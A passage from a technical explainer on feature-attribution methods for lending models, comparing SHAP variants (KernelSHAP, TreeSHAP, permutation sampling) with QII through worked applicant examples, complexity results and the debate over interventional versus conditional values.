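To fill in a table like this one, someone has to decide what a partly known application is worth. Lundberg and Lee define the value of a coalition $S$ as the model's expected output given the known features:

$$v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S].$$

This is a conditional value function. Under it, the 575 for income would be the average score of applicants with her income. But once several features are known, few or no applicants may match her on all of them, so the average has to come from a statistical model of how the features are related.

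Lundberg and Lee therefore simplify the calculation. If the features are independent, the other two can't be predicted from her income, so the missing values can come from any applicant. The program takes, say, 100 applications from the reference data, replaces the income on each with hers, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. If the model is also linear, a single run is enough, with each missing feature set to its average. This second shortcut can be misleading if the model isn't linear. For example, the average of a yes-or-no field such as home ownership might be 0.6, a value that no real application contains.

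Filling in the missing features with values from the whole dataset gives an interventional value function, whether or not the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional functions agree only when the features are independent. The name SHAP therefore refers to both a definition and an approximation that can differ from it. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, note that the popular algorithms KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute interventional values. Some researchers regard these as the better explanation anyway.

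### Switching features off and on

Three features have eight coalitions, but 20 have more than a million. With 100 reference applications per coalition, an exact calculation for one person would run the model more than 100 million times. Most general-purpose programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of coalitions.

The simplest approach follows the definition and adds features in a random order. An efficient version uses each order twice. According to the documentation of *permshap*, a function for the programming language R, the algorithm starts with every feature on and turns them off one at a time in the chosen order. It then turns them back on one at a time until all of them are on again. For the order missed payments, income, time with employer, the applicant's scores give:

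| Feature | Change when turned off | Contribution on the way down | Contribution on the way up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 480 to 655 | −175 | −125 | −150 |
| Income | 655 to 690 | −35 | −85 | −60 |
| Time with employer | 690 to 610 | +80 | +80 | +80 |

On the way up, the scores go from 610 to 485, then 400, then 480. One pass needs only two coalition values per feature, six in total here, and in this case it gives the exact answer. Missed payments and income interact, but each joins before the other in one direction and after it in the other, so they split the penalty equally.

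The same thing happens in any model whose interactions involve no more than two features, as the SHAP library's documentation explains. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, proves that pairing also makes KernelSHAP exact for such models. It also proves that permutation sampling has a further advantage, called additive recovery, which paired KernelSHAP lacks. In the simplest case, a feature doesn't interact with any other. Its contribution is the same wherever it comes in the order, like the 80 points for time with employer, so permutation sampling gets it right from a single order, even if other features interact in complicated ways.

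### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

KernelSHAP reaches the same values by a different route. It looks for the additive explanation that best fits the values of all the coalitions, using a weighted version of ordinary least-squares regression:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{z'} \pi(z') \left[ v(z') - g(z') \right]^2, \qquad \pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

Here $|z'|$ is the number of features that are switched on. For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the explanation has to fit those two exactly. The constant must therefore equal the average score, and the attributions must add up to the difference between the score being explained and that average.

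Very small and very large partial coalitions get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, 70 times smaller. LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but it chooses the weights by rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that their weights make the regression return the Shapley values. While writing the paper, they discovered that a parallel result already existed in econometrics. Van Batenburg later gave a fuller proof.

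With three features, all six partial coalitions have a weight of 1/3, so the applicant's case is easy to check by hand. Subtract 610 from each score in the table above to get the coalition's payoff. For each feature, add up the payoffs of the three partial coalitions that contain it:

- Missed payments: −125 − 210 − 45 = −380
- Income: −35 − 210 + 45 = −200
- Time with employer: 80 − 45 + 45 = 80

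In the best fit, the errors over the coalitions containing a feature add up to the same total for every feature. With three features, any two attributions therefore differ by half the difference between the total values of the coalitions containing each feature. This puts the attribution for missed payments 90 points below that for income, and the attribution for time with employer 140 points above it. The three must add up to −130, so income gets −60, missed payments get −150 and time with employer gets +80.

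When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, KernelSHAP samples them with probability proportional to their weights and fits the regression to the sample. Each sampled coalition helps estimate all the attributions, whereas the older sampling methods estimate each feature's attribution separately. According to the SHAP documentation, the default sample size is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. This covers every coalition of up to 11 features, so by default sampling error arises only in models with more features.

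The regression can also include a term for each pair of features. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses this regression to estimate the Shapley interaction index, which measures how much two features contribute together beyond what each contributes alone, averaged over coalitions of the others. For the applicant, the interaction between missed payments and income is −50, and separating it out leaves −125 for missed payments and −35 for income. In the paper's example, a model estimates the price of a house in San Francisco, and the ordinary SHAP values for latitude and longitude are both positive. When the explanation includes pairs, the positive effect of latitude disappears, because the combination of the two, which gives the location, raises the price. A full list of pairs is long, though, with 190 interactions for 20 features.

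### TreeSHAP

Some kinds of model have shortcuts that avoid sampling. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already found. The constant should be the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee give the intercept instead, which makes the sum wrong unless the feature averages times their coefficients add up to zero. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP calculates values for small components and combines them from the output back to the input, which is fast but approximate.

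The most important shortcut for tabular data is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and several colleagues published in 2020. It explains decision trees and models that add up the outputs of many trees. In its path-dependent mode, TreeSHAP computes the value of a coalition by working down the tree from the top. If a split uses a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the applicant's value; otherwise, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training cases that took each one.

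Repeating this for every coalition would take too long, since 50 features form about $10^{15}$ coalitions. TreeSHAP instead goes through each path from the root to a leaf once, keeping track of the combined weight of the coalitions of each size that lead to that leaf. Features that aren't on the path don't affect whether she reaches the leaf, so TreeSHAP leaves them out. The documentation of PlexusOne, a smaller implementation, gives the running time as proportional to $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each and a depth of $D$. A model with 500 trees, 32 leaves per tree and a depth of 5 needs on the order of 400,000 steps per person.

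The interventional mode compares the applicant with one reference case at a time and averages the results. In the example, the applicant is a man who lifts well, and the model hires only men who can lift. When he is compared with a woman who can't lift, sex and lifting ability each get 1/2, because both must change from her values to his for the model to hire. When he is compared with a man who can't lift, only lifting ability differs, so it gets 1. When he is compared with another man who lifts well, neither feature differs, so both get 0. These groups make up 10%, 40% and 50% of applicants, so the averages are 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting ability. The running time grows in proportion to the number of reference cases. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives what it describes as the first complete proof that this mode works.

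The two modes can disagree about the same man. Suppose the tree splits on sex first and then, for men only, on lifting ability:

| Known features | Interventional value | Path-dependent value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Male | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Good lifter | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only his sex is known, the interventional mode draws his lifting ability from all applicants, half of whom are good lifters. The path-dependent mode follows the branch for men, where five out of nine are good lifters, so its attributions are about 0.08 for sex and 0.42 for lifting ability.

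These values also differ from the conditional ones. Everyone in the data who lifts well is a man, so a conditional value function gives 1 when lifting ability is known, while the path-dependent mode gives 0.9. The path-dependent mode reflects a correlation only if the tree splits on the known feature before the unknown one. If the same hiring rule were written as a tree that splits on lifting ability first, his sex would get 0, because every training case in the branch for good lifters is a man. Both trees make the same decision about every possible applicant, so it's hard to see why their explanations of it should differ.

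*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample to the original claim that TreeSHAP computes SHAP values as Lundberg and Lee defined them. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but it is exact only for the value function of the mode in use.

### What the library computes by default

For tree models, the current documentation of the SHAP library lists "auto" as the default setting. Version 0.47 introduced this setting, and the earlier default was "interventional". Under "auto", the program uses the interventional mode if the user supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Two analysts who explain the same decision by the same model with default settings can therefore get different attributions if only one of them supplies a background dataset.

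For other models, the library's main interface also selects an algorithm automatically, based on the model and how the user wants to hide features. When the user supplies a table of background data, the standard treatment of hidden features in the SHAP documentation is interventional. However, the documentation for tree models still introduces SHAP values as relying on conditional expectations.

The units of the contributions also depend on the model. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a library for training tree models, they are by default in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. A contribution of +1 in log-odds raises one applicant's probability from 50% to 73%, but another's from 95% only to 98%. For a random forest from the scikit-learn library, the contributions are in probabilities, with a separate set for each class. An XGBoost user can also ask for probabilities,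 but only in the interventional mode.

By default, the tree program also checks that the attributions and the base value add up to the model's output. Users can choose a faster, approximate method that considers only one order of the features. According to the SHAP documentation, this method isn't consistent and gives too much weight to splits low in the tree. Its order depends on the tree, unlike Van Batenburg's fixed order, which is consistent because it is the same for every model.

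### When exact values are out of reach

Whether exact SHAP values can be calculated in a reasonable time depends on the model and the value function. When features are independent, the conditional and interventional values are the same. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that calculating them is then as hard as calculating the model's average output, up to a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

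One direction is easy: the attributions add up to the output minus the average, so anyone who has them can work out the average. For the other direction, note that a coalition's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. It is therefore enough to know $v_k$, the sum of the values of all coalitions of size $k$, for each $k$. Suppose there are $n$ yes-or-no features, and $p_j$ is the probability that feature $j$ has the applicant's value. Choose a positive number $t$ and raise each probability to $(p_j + t)/(1 + t)$. The average output $E_t$ under the new probabilities satisfies

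$$(1+t)^n E_t = v_0 + v_1 t + v_2 t^2 + \dots + v_n t^n.$$

Doing this for $n + 1$ different values of $t$ gives $n + 1$ linear equations, which determine the $n + 1$ sums. To find a feature's attribution, it is enough to calculate these sums twice, once with the feature set to the applicant's value and once with it set to the other value.

Exact SHAP values are easy to calculate for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, because the average output of these models is easy to calculate. Marcelo Arenas and colleagues independently proved a similar result for a class of logical circuits that includes binary decision diagrams. For logistic regression, calculating exact SHAP values is #P-hard when the output is a probability, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to difficult combinatorial puzzles, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. When the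 output is in log-odds, logistic regression is linear, so the attributions follow directly from the coefficients.

If the features are dependent, conditional SHAP values are hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered a model that just returns the value of one of its features. They proved that computing its SHAP values is #P-hard when the dataset itself is the distribution, although a single pass through the data gives the model's average output. So no correction to TreeSHAP could make it compute exact conditional values quickly, unless a class of problems that researchers believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

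Marzouk and colleagues extended the analysis to interventional values and to comparisons with a single reference case. For a distribution given by a dataset, the results of the two papers combine as follows:

| What the explanation covers | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a linear model | Fast | Hard |
| Score from one tree or a sum of trees | Fast | Hard |
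| Class chosen by a vote of many trees | Hard | Hard |
| Output of a neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard |

The second and third rows matter for lenders. A score that adds up the outputs of many trees can be explained quickly, but an approval or refusal decided by a vote among the same trees is hard to explain exactly. A lender that uses TreeSHAP on the score avoids this harder problem, though an explanation of the decision might be more useful to the applicant. For neural networks, even a comparison with one reference case is hard. For trees and linear models, however, Marzouk and colleagues showed that interventional values remain fast to compute for a much wider range of distributions than the ones TreeSHAP uses, including some in which hidden factors link the features.

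These are worst-case results for a growing number of features, and they have little bearing on a model with ten features. According to RDocumentation, exact versions of KernelSHAP and permutation sampling give identical results, and the R programs run both quickly for up to eight features. Explanations of a neural-network credit model with 60 features, however, will usually be estimates.

### How sampling error changes the order of the reasons

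Lundberg and Lee tested their estimator on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100. For each tree, they picked one input and one feature and repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the older sampling method to reach similar accuracy, while LIME could settle on quite different values. This narrow test measures the error in one feature's estimated contribution, but someone who receives a list of reasons may care more about whether they are in the right order.

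A small example shows how the order can go wrong. Suppose a second applicant scores 435, which is 175 points below average. Taken separately, missed payments cost him 50 points, income 45 and debts 20, and the model takes off another 60 because he has all three problems. The exact attributions divide the 60 points equally. A single pass of permutation sampling, off and on again, gives half of the 60 points to the first feature in the order, half to the last and nothing to the one in the middle:

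| | Missed payments | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | −70 | −65 | −40 |
| Missed payments in the middle | −50 | −75 | −50 |
| Income in the middle | −80 | −45 | −50 |
| Debts in the middle | −80 | −75 | −20 |

From one pass in three, he would conclude that income was the main reason for his low score, and from another, that debts mattered more than income. Every row adds up to −175, so each estimate satisfies local accuracy, however far its individual numbers are from the exact ones. Checking that the attributions match the score would therefore not reveal the errors.

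More passes reduce the error. After 10 passes, the average would still rank income above missed payments about 28% of the time, and after 100 passes about 2% of the time. Sampling is unnecessary with three features, since there are only eight coalitions to check, but a large model can have many close attributions and many interactions of this kind.

Fumagalli and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as particularly effective in practice but difficult to analyse theoretically. *Shapley Values* partly addresses this by proving that the errors of both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. An analyst can therefore use the variation between repeated estimates to put a margin of error on each attribution. If the margin for the difference between two features' attributions includes zero, the analyst has no good basis for ranking one above the other.

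The reference data are another source of error, even for methods that calculate the Shapley values exactly. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background cases for trees, and the R programs draw 200 if the user doesn't supply any. If half of all applicants are approved, the approval rate in a random sample of 100 will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and in a sample of 1,000 by about 1.6. This error carries over to the base value and the attributions, and adding more coalitions doesn't reduce it.

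The library lets users set a random seed so that a sampled explanation is the same every time. This is useful for record-keeping, but it can hide how much the explanation depends on the seed. A lender that always uses the same seed and the same 100 reference cases will give the second applicant the same main reason whenever he asks, even if most other seeds would have produced a different one.

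## Where QII and SHAP coincide and where they differ

For the man who lifts well, QII and interventional SHAP both give 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting ability. An analyst using QII starts from the real applicant and measures what changes when some of his features become random, while an analyst using SHAP starts from random people and measures what changes when some of their features take his values. Lundberg and Lee described the two as equivalent ways of estimating SHAP values when features are independent. Interventional SHAP values also match QII when features are correlated, no matter how strongly, which a short game-theoretic argument explains.

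### Two games with one Shapley value

Let $f$ be the output, $x$ the applicant's features and $R$ a random case from the reference distribution. The interventional SHAP payoff of a coalition $S$ is the average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values, minus the overall average:

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, R_{N \setminus S})] - E[f(R)].$$

The QII payoff is the drop in output when the features in $S$ become random:

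$$w(S) = f(x) - E[f(x_{N \setminus S}, R_S)].$$

Randomising $S$ is the same as keeping everything outside $S$. The two terms of $w(S)$ are therefore $v(N)$ and $v(N \setminus S)$, each with the overall average added, and the average cancels:

$$w(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S).$$

Game theorists call $w$ the dual of $v$. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (2026) explains that in a voting game, a coalition wins in the dual if it can block everyone else from winning in the original.

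The two games can look very different. Take the woman who can't lift, rejected by the model that requires both features. In the QII game, as before, only randomising both features together raises her chance of being hired, from 0 to 0.5. In the SHAP game, giving a random applicant either of her two values is enough to lower the chance from 0.5 to 0. Yet each feature's Shapley value is −0.25 in both games. (The QII figures given earlier for her were positive because they measured changes to her actual outcome, a rejection.)

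To see why, put the features in some order and look at feature $i$. Its marginal contribution in the dual game is

$$w(\mathrm{Pre}_i \cup \{i\}) - w(\mathrm{Pre}_i) = v(N \setminus \mathrm{Pre}_i) - v(N \setminus (\mathrm{Pre}_i \cup \{i\})).$$

The right-hand side is what $i$ adds in the original game to the features that come after it. Reversing the order puts those features before it. So $i$'s contribution in the QII game under any order equals its contribution in the SHAP game under the reverse order, and its average contribution over all orders is the same in both games. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) traces the general result to work by Funaki in 1996.

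The applicant who scored 480 shows what the averaging does. If the values in her table of eight coalitions are interventional, her numbers are:

| Feature | Effect of randomising it alone | Effect of keeping it alone | Shapley value in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −175 | −125 | −150 |
| Income | −85 | −35 | −60 |
| Time with employer | +80 | +80 | +80 |

QII randomises her missed payments, which removes the whole 50-point penalty for combining them with a low income. SHAP gives her missed payments to a random applicant, which doesn't trigger the penalty. Permutation sampling follows the QII game when it starts from her full application and randomises one feature at a time, and the SHAP game when it starts from a random applicant and substitutes her features one at a time.

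Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, compare the two directions with backward and forward selection, in which a statistician removes variables from a full model or adds them to an empty one. They note that the two games don't agree for every weighting of the orders. For example, if missed payments always came first, missed payments would get −175 in one game and −125 in the other. The Banzhaf index is the same in both games because it weights every coalition equally, and so gives a coalition and its mirror image the same weight.

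### Does QII draw features jointly or separately?

The equality requires both methods to draw replacement values in the same way. Interventional SHAP takes all the missing values for one run of the model from a single random case. Merrick and Taly write that QII instead draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi describe QII the same way and call the resulting distribution "contrived". Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) repeat this reading in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* and add that KernelSHAP works slightly differently from QII. Separate draws would break even the link between the two education fields in the Adult data, so a randomised record could combine "Preschool" with the number for a doctorate.

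In the 2016 paper, Datta and colleagues draw a set's values from the joint distribution of its features, rather than drawing each feature separately, so that the set behaves like a single input. Their estimator goes through the dataset one record at a time and takes all the replacement values from that record. The total of a person's shares also fits joint draws, because it is the probability that a random person gets a different outcome. For the man who lifts well, under the model that requires both features, this total is 0.5. With separate draws, a random case would be a male good lifter with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the total would be 0.55.

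The QII privacy proof also suggests that replacement values for a set of features are drawn together from one record. The proof says that one record can change a set's influence by at most $1/n$, which is true only if each record supplies one complete set of replacement values. If the features were drawn separately, the same record could contribute values to many combinations, and the limit would be larger for sets of two or more features.

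QII as defined uses joint draws, so the figures that Merrick and Taly report for it belong to a variant. The confusion probably comes from a later sentence in which Datta and colleagues say that their interventions are "drawn independently from the priors of the given input". Read alone, this could mean a separate draw for each feature, but the formula that follows draws the replacement case as a whole, independently of the person whose features it replaces.

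### The moving company under each method

The differences are easiest to see in the payoffs. For the man who lifts well and the model that hires only men who can lift, the average output under each method is:

| Known features | Conditional | Joint draws | Separate draws | Uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Male | 0.556 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good lifter | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
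| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the uniform column, all four combinations of features are equally likely, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 work. Joint and separate draws differ only in the first row, because no other row has two features missing at once. A model with 20 features has far more coalitions that leave out several features, so the choice between joint and separate draws could matter more.

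Averaging over the two orders gives these attributions:

| Method | Sex | Lifting ability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | (0.056 + 0)/2 = 0.028 | (0.5 + 0.444)/2 = 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP, and QII with joint draws | (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 | (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 |
| QII with separate draws | (0.05 + 0.1)/2 = 0.075 | (0.45 + 0.5)/2 = 0.475 |
| Uniform draws | (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375 | (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375 |

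For the same man and the model that hires all men, the attributions are:

| Method | Sex | Lifting ability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KernelSHAP, and QII with either kind of draw | 0.10 | 0 |
| Uniform draws | 0.50 | 0 |

This model never uses lifting ability, but conditional SHAP gives it half the credit. This is because learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, just as learning his sex does. Drawing features jointly or separately gives the same result here because the model depends on only one feature.

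Merrick and Taly consider the results from uniform draws intuitively correct for both models, because those results give equal credit to two features that the model uses in the same way and none to a feature it doesn't use. They also warn that uniform draws can come largely from irrelevant parts of the feature space. In this example, a quarter of the draws are women who lift well, but there are no such women in the data.

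### Score, log-odds or decision

QII and SHAP reports often differ because they explain different outputs. Datta and colleagues' individual reports explain the decision, while people usually apply SHAP to a score, a probability or log-odds. Neither method requires that choice of output. A lender could produce a QII report by running interventional SHAP on its decisions, or could apply QII to its scores.

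The choice can change the report considerably. Suppose the applicant's score is a simple sum of points, and compare her with someone who is average in every respect. Her score of 480 is 130 points lower, and the threshold is 600:

| Feature | Share of the score | Share of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −150 | −0.83 |
| Income | −60 | −0.33 |
| Time with employer | +80 | +0.17 |

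Time with employer influences the score more than income does, but it influences the decision less. It changes the decision only for someone with her low income and an average payment record, whose score it raises from 550 to 630. Income still gets a third of a point, even though raising it to the average would leave her refused, because an otherwise average applicant with her income would fall below the threshold. A feature can therefore have a sizeable share in an explanation of the decision even if it could not have changed that decision.

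*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows how attributions depend on which output is explained, using a logistic model with two independent, normally distributed features. Suppose the features are income and time with employer, each measured from its average and scaled to have a coefficient of 1. The log-odds of repayment are then the sum of the two. Income has a standard deviation of 2, and time with employer has a standard deviation of 1. The lender approves anyone whose log-odds are at least zero.

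An applicant whose income is 1 unit below average and whose time with employer is 1.2 units below average is refused. The formulas, which use an approximation to the logistic curve for probabilities, give her these attributions:

| Output explained | Income | Time with employer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Probability | −0.219 | −0.197 |
| Decision | −0.308 | −0.192 |

Time with employer is the main reason for her low log-odds, and income is the main reason for her low probability and her refusal. The order changes because incomes vary more than time with employer, and the spread of the features has no effect on the log-odds scale. Given only her income, the chance of refusal is 84%, since few people have been with an employer long enough to make up for it. Given only her time with her employer, it is 73%, because a good income could more easily outweigh a short time in the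 job.

Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases with these standard deviations to see how often such disagreements occur. When the average log-odds were 0, the feature with the largest attribution for the log-odds differed from the one for the decision in 7% of cases, and a feature counted in a person's favour on one scale but against her on the other in 22%. When the average was 1, these rates were 11% and 24%. Log-odds and probabilities agreed almost perfectly when the features varied little, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over a short range. These rates come from an artificial model with two features, so they show that the problem can be common but not how common it is in lending.

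A feature's attribution can have different signs for the log-odds and the decision because learning the feature's value both shifts the expected log-odds and reduces the uncertainty about them. Only the shift affects attributions for log-odds. Suppose the average log-odds are 1 and an applicant is exactly average in both features. Her attributions for log-odds are both zero. But the lender approves only 67% of applicants, so her attributions for being approved sum to 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, with 0.24 for income and 0.09 for time with employer. An average income helps her because it rules out a very low one. If her income were slightly below average, its attribution would be negative for log-odds and positive for the decision.

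Attributions for decisions also jump at the threshold. When the average log-odds are zero, an applicant who is almost exactly average but just above the threshold gets about +0.25 for each feature, while a similar applicant just below it gets about −0.25 for each. The opposite signs make sense because the decisions were opposite, but they hide how similar the two applications were.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output in use, which is the decision when a bank accepts or rejects applications and the probability when it estimates defaults. Explaining the decision seems right for an applicant who asks why she was refused. But the decision doesn't show how far she fell short, since scores of 599 and 480 both count as 0, and a lender that sets interest rates from the score ought to explain the score. The SHAP library explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds by default, which is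 harder to defend here because applicants don't receive log-odds and few could interpret a contribution to them.

### Other quantities and faster algorithms

Lundberg and Lee call QII a broader framework than SHAP because it covers more than attributions for single predictions. Some of QII's group measures can still be calculated from individual SHAP values. A gap in approval rates is one group's average decision minus another's, and Shapley values are additive, so each feature's attribution for the gap is the difference between its average attributions in the two groups. This holds as long as randomising features never reverses which group does better. Under the men-only model, sex gets +0.1 for every man and −0.9 for every woman, and the difference of 1 is the whole gap between a 100% and a 0% approval rate. The same method doesn't work for the ratio of two approval rates, which would need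 its own QII calculation.

Datta and colleagues also suggest that if only a few features can be changed at once, an analyst could average over small sets alone. Under QII, this leaves most of the applicant's own values in place, so the result describes cases close to hers. In the SHAP game, it would keep only a few of her values, so the result would describe people who are mostly unlike her.

SHAP's main practical advantage is its software. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compared 24 algorithms for Shapley explanations and found that those designed for a particular type of model are much faster than general ones. The paper, which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, calls their *shap* package the most famous in the field, citing its many stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

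Because the two games have the same Shapley values, these algorithms can also compute QII, but the threshold limits their use. For a single decision tree, a lender can replace the score at each leaf with 1 for approval or 0 for refusal and run interventional TreeSHAP on the result. If the model sums 500 trees, the threshold applies to the total, so relabelling individual leaves can't reproduce the decision, and the lender would usually have to use sampling instead.

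## Whether correlated features should be separated

QII and interventional SHAP break the correlations between the features they keep and the ones they replace, while conditional SHAP preserves them. Researchers disagree about which approach is right. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are older people with high incomes and the other half are younger people with low incomes. One model approves everyone with a high income, another approves everyone who is older, and a third requires both. All three models make the same decision about every real applicant.

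All three approve an older applicant with a high income, whose outcome is therefore 0.5 above the average approval rate. Her attributions are:

| Model | Interventional: age | Interventional: income | Conditional: age | Conditional: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Age only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both required | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The interventional values show which fields each model uses. The conditional values are the same for all three models because they depend only on the outputs for people who appear in the data.

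### The case for breaking correlations

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional values with an example equivalent to the income-only model. Age has no effect on this model's output, yet the conditional value function gives it half the credit.

Their argument separates an applicant's real income from the number in the income field. Her real income may depend on her age, and both may depend on things the lender never records. Inside the computer, matters are simpler, because the fields are the causes of the output. To find the effect of a cause, an experimenter sets it to a chosen value and leaves everything else alone, which Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes as "do". Typing a new number into the income field doesn't change the age field. The fields outside the chosen set $S$ therefore keep their usual joint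 distribution, and the expected output $Y$ is

$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})].$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. A conditional expectation instead describes what an observer would predict after seeing a high income and inferring what they can from it about age.

The argument does not require knowing how age and income affect each other in the world. It also implies that Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP was wrong and their shortcut was right, so researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations better were making it worse. Janzing and colleagues say that the QII paper already contained these ideas, at least implicitly.

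Their experiments on randomly generated linear models add little to the argument. They defined the correct attribution as each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, and found that interventional values came closer to it than conditional ones. But this formula is the interventional value for a linear model, so their definition guaranteed the result.

Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an analyst checking a lender's model for fairness may see a sizeable attribution for a feature the lender had to exclude, and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

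Conditional values can also have the wrong sign. In a lending version of one of their examples, a model gives 100 points for a permanent job and 1 point for a savings account. A third of applicants have both, a third have only the job, and a third have only the account. For an applicant with a job and no account, the conditional value of lacking an account is about +16, because everyone without an account in this population has a job. For an applicant with both, the conditional value of having the account is about −8. She might conclude that she should close it, although doing so would lower her score by a point. The interventional values are −0.67 and +0.33, and their signs match the account's effect on the score.

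Another difficulty is that conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists, even if the model ignores some of them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether a person would die within five years. It was trained on US health survey data for 25,535 people. When the researchers added body mass index to the list of features to explain, without changing the model, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit and reduced the shares of the other features. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero.

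This dependence also explains why Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional values violate additivity. They explain two models, each with only the feature it uses, and then explain the sum of the models with both features. If the analyst lists both features every time, the attributions add up, because a conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages. The underlying problem is that adding a column the model does not use can change its explanation.

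### Applicants who could not exist

The objection to interventional values is that computing them can require unrealistic records. For example, a 22-year-old who is given a random applicant's length of employment might end up with 30 years in her job. The lender never trained its model on such a record, so the output for it may be arbitrary, yet it counts as much in the average as the output for a plausible applicant. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland therefore developed methods in 2019 that estimate the conditional values when features are dependent. Chen and colleagues attribute the complaint about "impossible data points" to Christopher Frye and his co-authors.

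All three researchers who introduced QII later worked on the problem. Yair Zick co-wrote *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2019), which criticises QII for needing the classifier's output on records outside the dataset. In its example of medical records of men and women, the classifier might have to decide how to treat pregnant men.

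A year earlier, *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel, Datta and colleagues, 2018) had studied the consequences for training. It describes a lender whose applicants' ages and incomes are strongly correlated, as in the example above. A training algorithm that only minimises errors on real applicants does not favour a model that uses income over one that uses age, so chance may determine which one the lender gets. A refused applicant could then see age given as the main reason one month and income the next, although the lender's decisions about real applicants have not changed.

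Their theorem concerns a region of unusual records that contains at most a share $\varepsilon$ of real records. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that randomising a feature moves a record from outside this region into it. Then there is a model that differs from the lender's on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of real records and gives the feature an average influence of at least $\gamma/2$. There is also one that gives it an average influence of at most $1 - \gamma/2$. In the age and income example, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, so the limits are 0.25 and 0.75. This guarantee is weak, because a single model with an influence of 0.5 satisfies both conditions. The example is more convincing, because the average influence of age is 0.5 in the age-only model and 0 in the income-only model.

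Sen and colleagues propose changing the model rather than the influence measure. An auditor looks for a feature with suspicious influence, the lender creates records in which that feature is randomized, and someone supplies the correct decision for each. The lender then adds these records to the training data and retrains the model. The researchers tested this on the Adult data, the arrest data and loans from the lending site LendingClub. They trained one model to supply the correct decisions, and a second on data with artificial correlations, which they created by removing some kinds of people. Over 20 rounds, with 200 altered records in each, the influences in the second model moved close to those in the first, and its accuracy on ordinary records did not fall. Adding the same number of ordinary records had little effect on the influences.

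The remedy requires correct answers for unusual people. In the experiments, the first model readily supplied them. A real lender would have to lend to some young people with high incomes to learn whether they repay, and there is no correct answer to find for a pregnant man. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that records far from the data might require real experiments.

Sliwinski and colleagues instead propose a measure that never runs the model. It uses only the recorded cases and the decisions about them:

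$$\phi(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} (y - x)\,\alpha(\lVert y - x \rVert)\,s(x,y),$$

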